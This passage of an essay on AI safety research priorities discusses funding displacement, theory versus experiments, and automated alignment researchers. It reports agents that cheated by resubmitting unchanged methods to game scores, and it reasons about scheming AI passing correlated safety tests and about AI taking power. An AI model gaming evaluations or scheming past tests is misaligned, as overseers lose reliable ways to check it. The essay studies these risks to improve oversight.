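But better methods can make people safer even when a company responds by spending less. In the earlier example from Gordon and Loeb's model, an organisation with an expected loss of 100 spent 25 on security and cut that loss to 50. If outside researchers made each pound of its spending four times as effective, it would spend only 18.75, and the remaining loss would fall to 25. The September argument is therefore strongest against outsiders who do a company's routine work for it, and weaker against those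 who invent and publish cheaper or better mitigations.

The author describes a second equilibrium, in awareness of risk. Visible incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who then demand more safety. If outside work prevents those incidents, the alarm and the extra safety work don't follow. Unless donors can pay for more safety than an alarmed society would have demanded, their money may achieve little in the long run. The author thinks preventing small incidents could even be slightly harmful if a frightening but contained one would have led to a treaty.

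This reasoning has several exceptions. It does not apply to ambitious alignment research, which rarely affects the number of incidents this year and which companies would not do anyway. The same is true of research on how countries could verify a treaty. Political advocacy may become more valuable after an incident. Safety staff inside companies can also be useful, especially if they stop an employer from hiding a fault to improve a score. Once AI systems can take power from people, preventing incidents becomes essential because there may be no chance to learn from the first one.

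One objection is that incidents hurt people, and nobody can ensure that only the instructive ones happen. The author admits that an early incident might also prompt just enough safety work to prevent the larger one that would have changed the law.

Companies responded to the 2026 break-ins by pausing some work and extending their monitoring, which fits the second equilibrium. Testing the first would require budget data showing whether companies cut their own safety work when outsiders did more, and companies don't publish that data. The author thinks such displacement has had only a small effect so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to the most serious risks. If so, displacement doesn't explain much of the existing pattern, but funders have reason to watch for it when making future grants.

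### Do researchers choose the easy problems?

Some researchers say their colleagues choose problems that are tractable or useful to a company over the ones that matter most. Resolution's founders similarly say that safety research at the leading developers has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical, and that anyone who joins one to do something different will find it hard to resist urgent work. They give this as one reason for staying independent, though they expect to feel the same pressure. One Summit attendee complained that most safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the developers.

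If the charge is right, researchers will tend to favour questions they can answer by running a model and scoring it. Silva found that almost all safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers. More than a fifth of safety papers design attacks, while only 0.4 percent audit a system. Quantitative results are customary at machine-learning conferences in every subject, which explains some of this pattern, but ethics papers at the same conferences and elsewhere use fewer of them.

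The same data suggest that commercial value doesn't decide everything. About 38 percent of the safety papers analyse the inside of a model, work that few customers ask for. Researchers seem to be drawn to convenient experiments whether or not a company can sell the results.

Choosing a tractable problem can also be good judgement. An important problem is a poor use of a career if nobody can make progress on it, which is why O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability. Criticism of researchers for choosing tractable problems is persuasive only if they reject problems they could make progress on in several years because they could not do so in one.

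Incentives do not always favour short projects. A mathematician can build a reputation on a single theorem that took a decade, and tenure gives a professor the job security to work for that long. Safe Superintelligence promised its investors one product at an unknown date and still raised billions. By 2026, researchers also had a financial reason to consider theory, because Resolution was offering salaries well above those at universities. Daniel Murfet, one of its founders, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

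These opportunities mostly go to people with established reputations. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but does not plan to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that hiring experienced theorists could leave fewer of them to start other organisations or train newcomers. A student interested in theory may therefore still start with a short fellowship and a benchmark project, even in a year of record funding for theory.

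### The case for studying current models

Researchers who prefer experiments say theory has low standing because it has achieved little. For many years alignment theorists had no capable AI systems to test their ideas on, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute eventually moved away from its theoretical programme. Resolution's founders, who are theorists themselves, concede that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models.

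With current models, researchers can at least find out when they are wrong. A team that predicts a training method will reduce sycophancy can find out the same day whether it does. One compromise is to deliberately create a small model with a fault that researchers fear in larger ones, then study how the fault arises and which treatments remove it. This lets them investigate a future problem without waiting for a dangerous system. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated this approach fairly well, ranking it 22nd.

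The history of science supports this preference up to a point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) notes that many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, an invisible medium thought to carry light. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Individual scientists often judge badly, but a field tends to correct itself when people can easily test hypotheses. Progress has been less reliable in fields such as psychology, where tests are less decisive.

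In the aether example, physicists needed both experiment and theory, and mistakes in alignment may be harder to correct than mistakes in physics. Developers cannot safely test a possibly hostile superhuman system by giving it real power. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, weaker models and signals from inside the model, and then judge what it implies for the real system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most dangerous errors will occur in this judgement. Current models provide the best evidence available, but a theory of when good behaviour carries over to new situations would help researchers interpret it.

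If theory has had little support mainly because it made slow progress, its funding should rise when researchers have reason to expect faster progress. Resolution was founded after coding agents had improved rapidly and AI systems had begun to produce new mathematics, and its founders cite both developments as reasons to try now. That timing fits the explanation, but the same developments also convinced people that superintelligence might arrive soon, which could have made funders more willing to give money whatever they thought of theory's past record.

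### Automated researchers and measurable faults

Chen and colleagues compared their automated researchers with human experts, and the result suggests which kind of safety work will get cheaper first. They recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a training method. The experts submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them.

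For all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than the best human idea did, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do better. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while the people closed 20 percent.

The contest was uneven because the agents could see each score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned its score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed this. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

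A second experiment gives better evidence of what human experts add. Chen and colleagues ran the agents on faults with good benchmarks, 30 times starting from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the two groups did about equally well.

In another trial, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the alignment of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audit covered only those faults, so the two versions could differ greatly in other ways.

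The agents also behaved in ways that would matter more in exploratory work. They tended to settle on one approach for each fault, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique from an existing paper. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents did propose more novel methods when required to. In open-ended audits, the novel method for sycophancy did worse, but the one for power seeking did much better.

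Automation can also extend beyond mitigation. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, a question in scalable oversight. Methods were scored by the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 on one set of chat data. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training.

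Scalable oversight is usually foundational research, so this result suggests that having a score matters more than whether the work is mitigation or foundational. Someone first had to turn a vague worry about supervising superhuman AI into a score. Agents could then improve that score easily, although a high score on one dataset does not show that people could supervise a superhuman system.

### Errors that nobody notices

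Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Checking a proof is a crisp task, while deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one is fuzzy. People's judgement on fuzzy questions may be systematically wrong. If developers train AI agents to do research using that judgement, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting.

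Some safety researchers think automated research will be harder to check than human research for other reasons too. AI agents make errors that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might store a secret test of scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people from different laboratories.

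A calculation shows how shared mistakes can mislead. Suppose a scheming AI would pass any one of five safety tests 20 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all five with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03 percent. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, in which case the AI passes every one. The true probability is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.05$$

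This is more than 150 times the first figure. Automation makes it easy to run a thousand more tests, but they would not help if they had the same flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues predict that mitigating measurable faults will become much cheaper, while the judgement needed to decide whether a whole system is safe will remain scarce. Chen and colleagues largely agree. They limited their claims to faults with benchmarks or automated audits, and they imagine people choosing the benchmarks while agents search for methods. Their results support the prediction about measurable faults, but they did not test whether judgement will remain scarce.

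Resolution, whose founders include two of Bowkis's co-authors, hopes to automate theory as well. Resolution argues that theory has an advantage over benchmarks because a proof gives researchers another way to reject bad ideas. Suppose one in a hundred ideas from AI agents is sound, and a benchmark passes every sound idea and a tenth of the unsound ones. About 9 percent of the ideas that pass are then sound. If a mathematical check keeps the sound ideas and rejects nine-tenths of the remaining unsound ones, the share rises to about 50 percent, and people have far fewer ideas to examine.

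The advantage depends on the proof using definitions and assumptions that fit real models. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that their theories will describe simplified versions of real systems. An agent could correctly prove that a training method is safe under an assumption that no real model satisfies. Choosing assumptions is a fuzzy task, so researchers who rely on proofs still have to make difficult judgements, some of them at an earlier stage. The founders are not confident that automation will succeed in time, and they plan to check theoretical results with experiments.

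Automation might also help with problems that have no score yet. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. An obscure fault could then be measured within days, and agents could start work on it almost immediately. This would speed up the work Dai considers most valuable, which is making illegible problems legible. But it would only work for faults that someone had already seen a few times, and the problems that worry him most may not appear in any transcript before a company releases the AI system.
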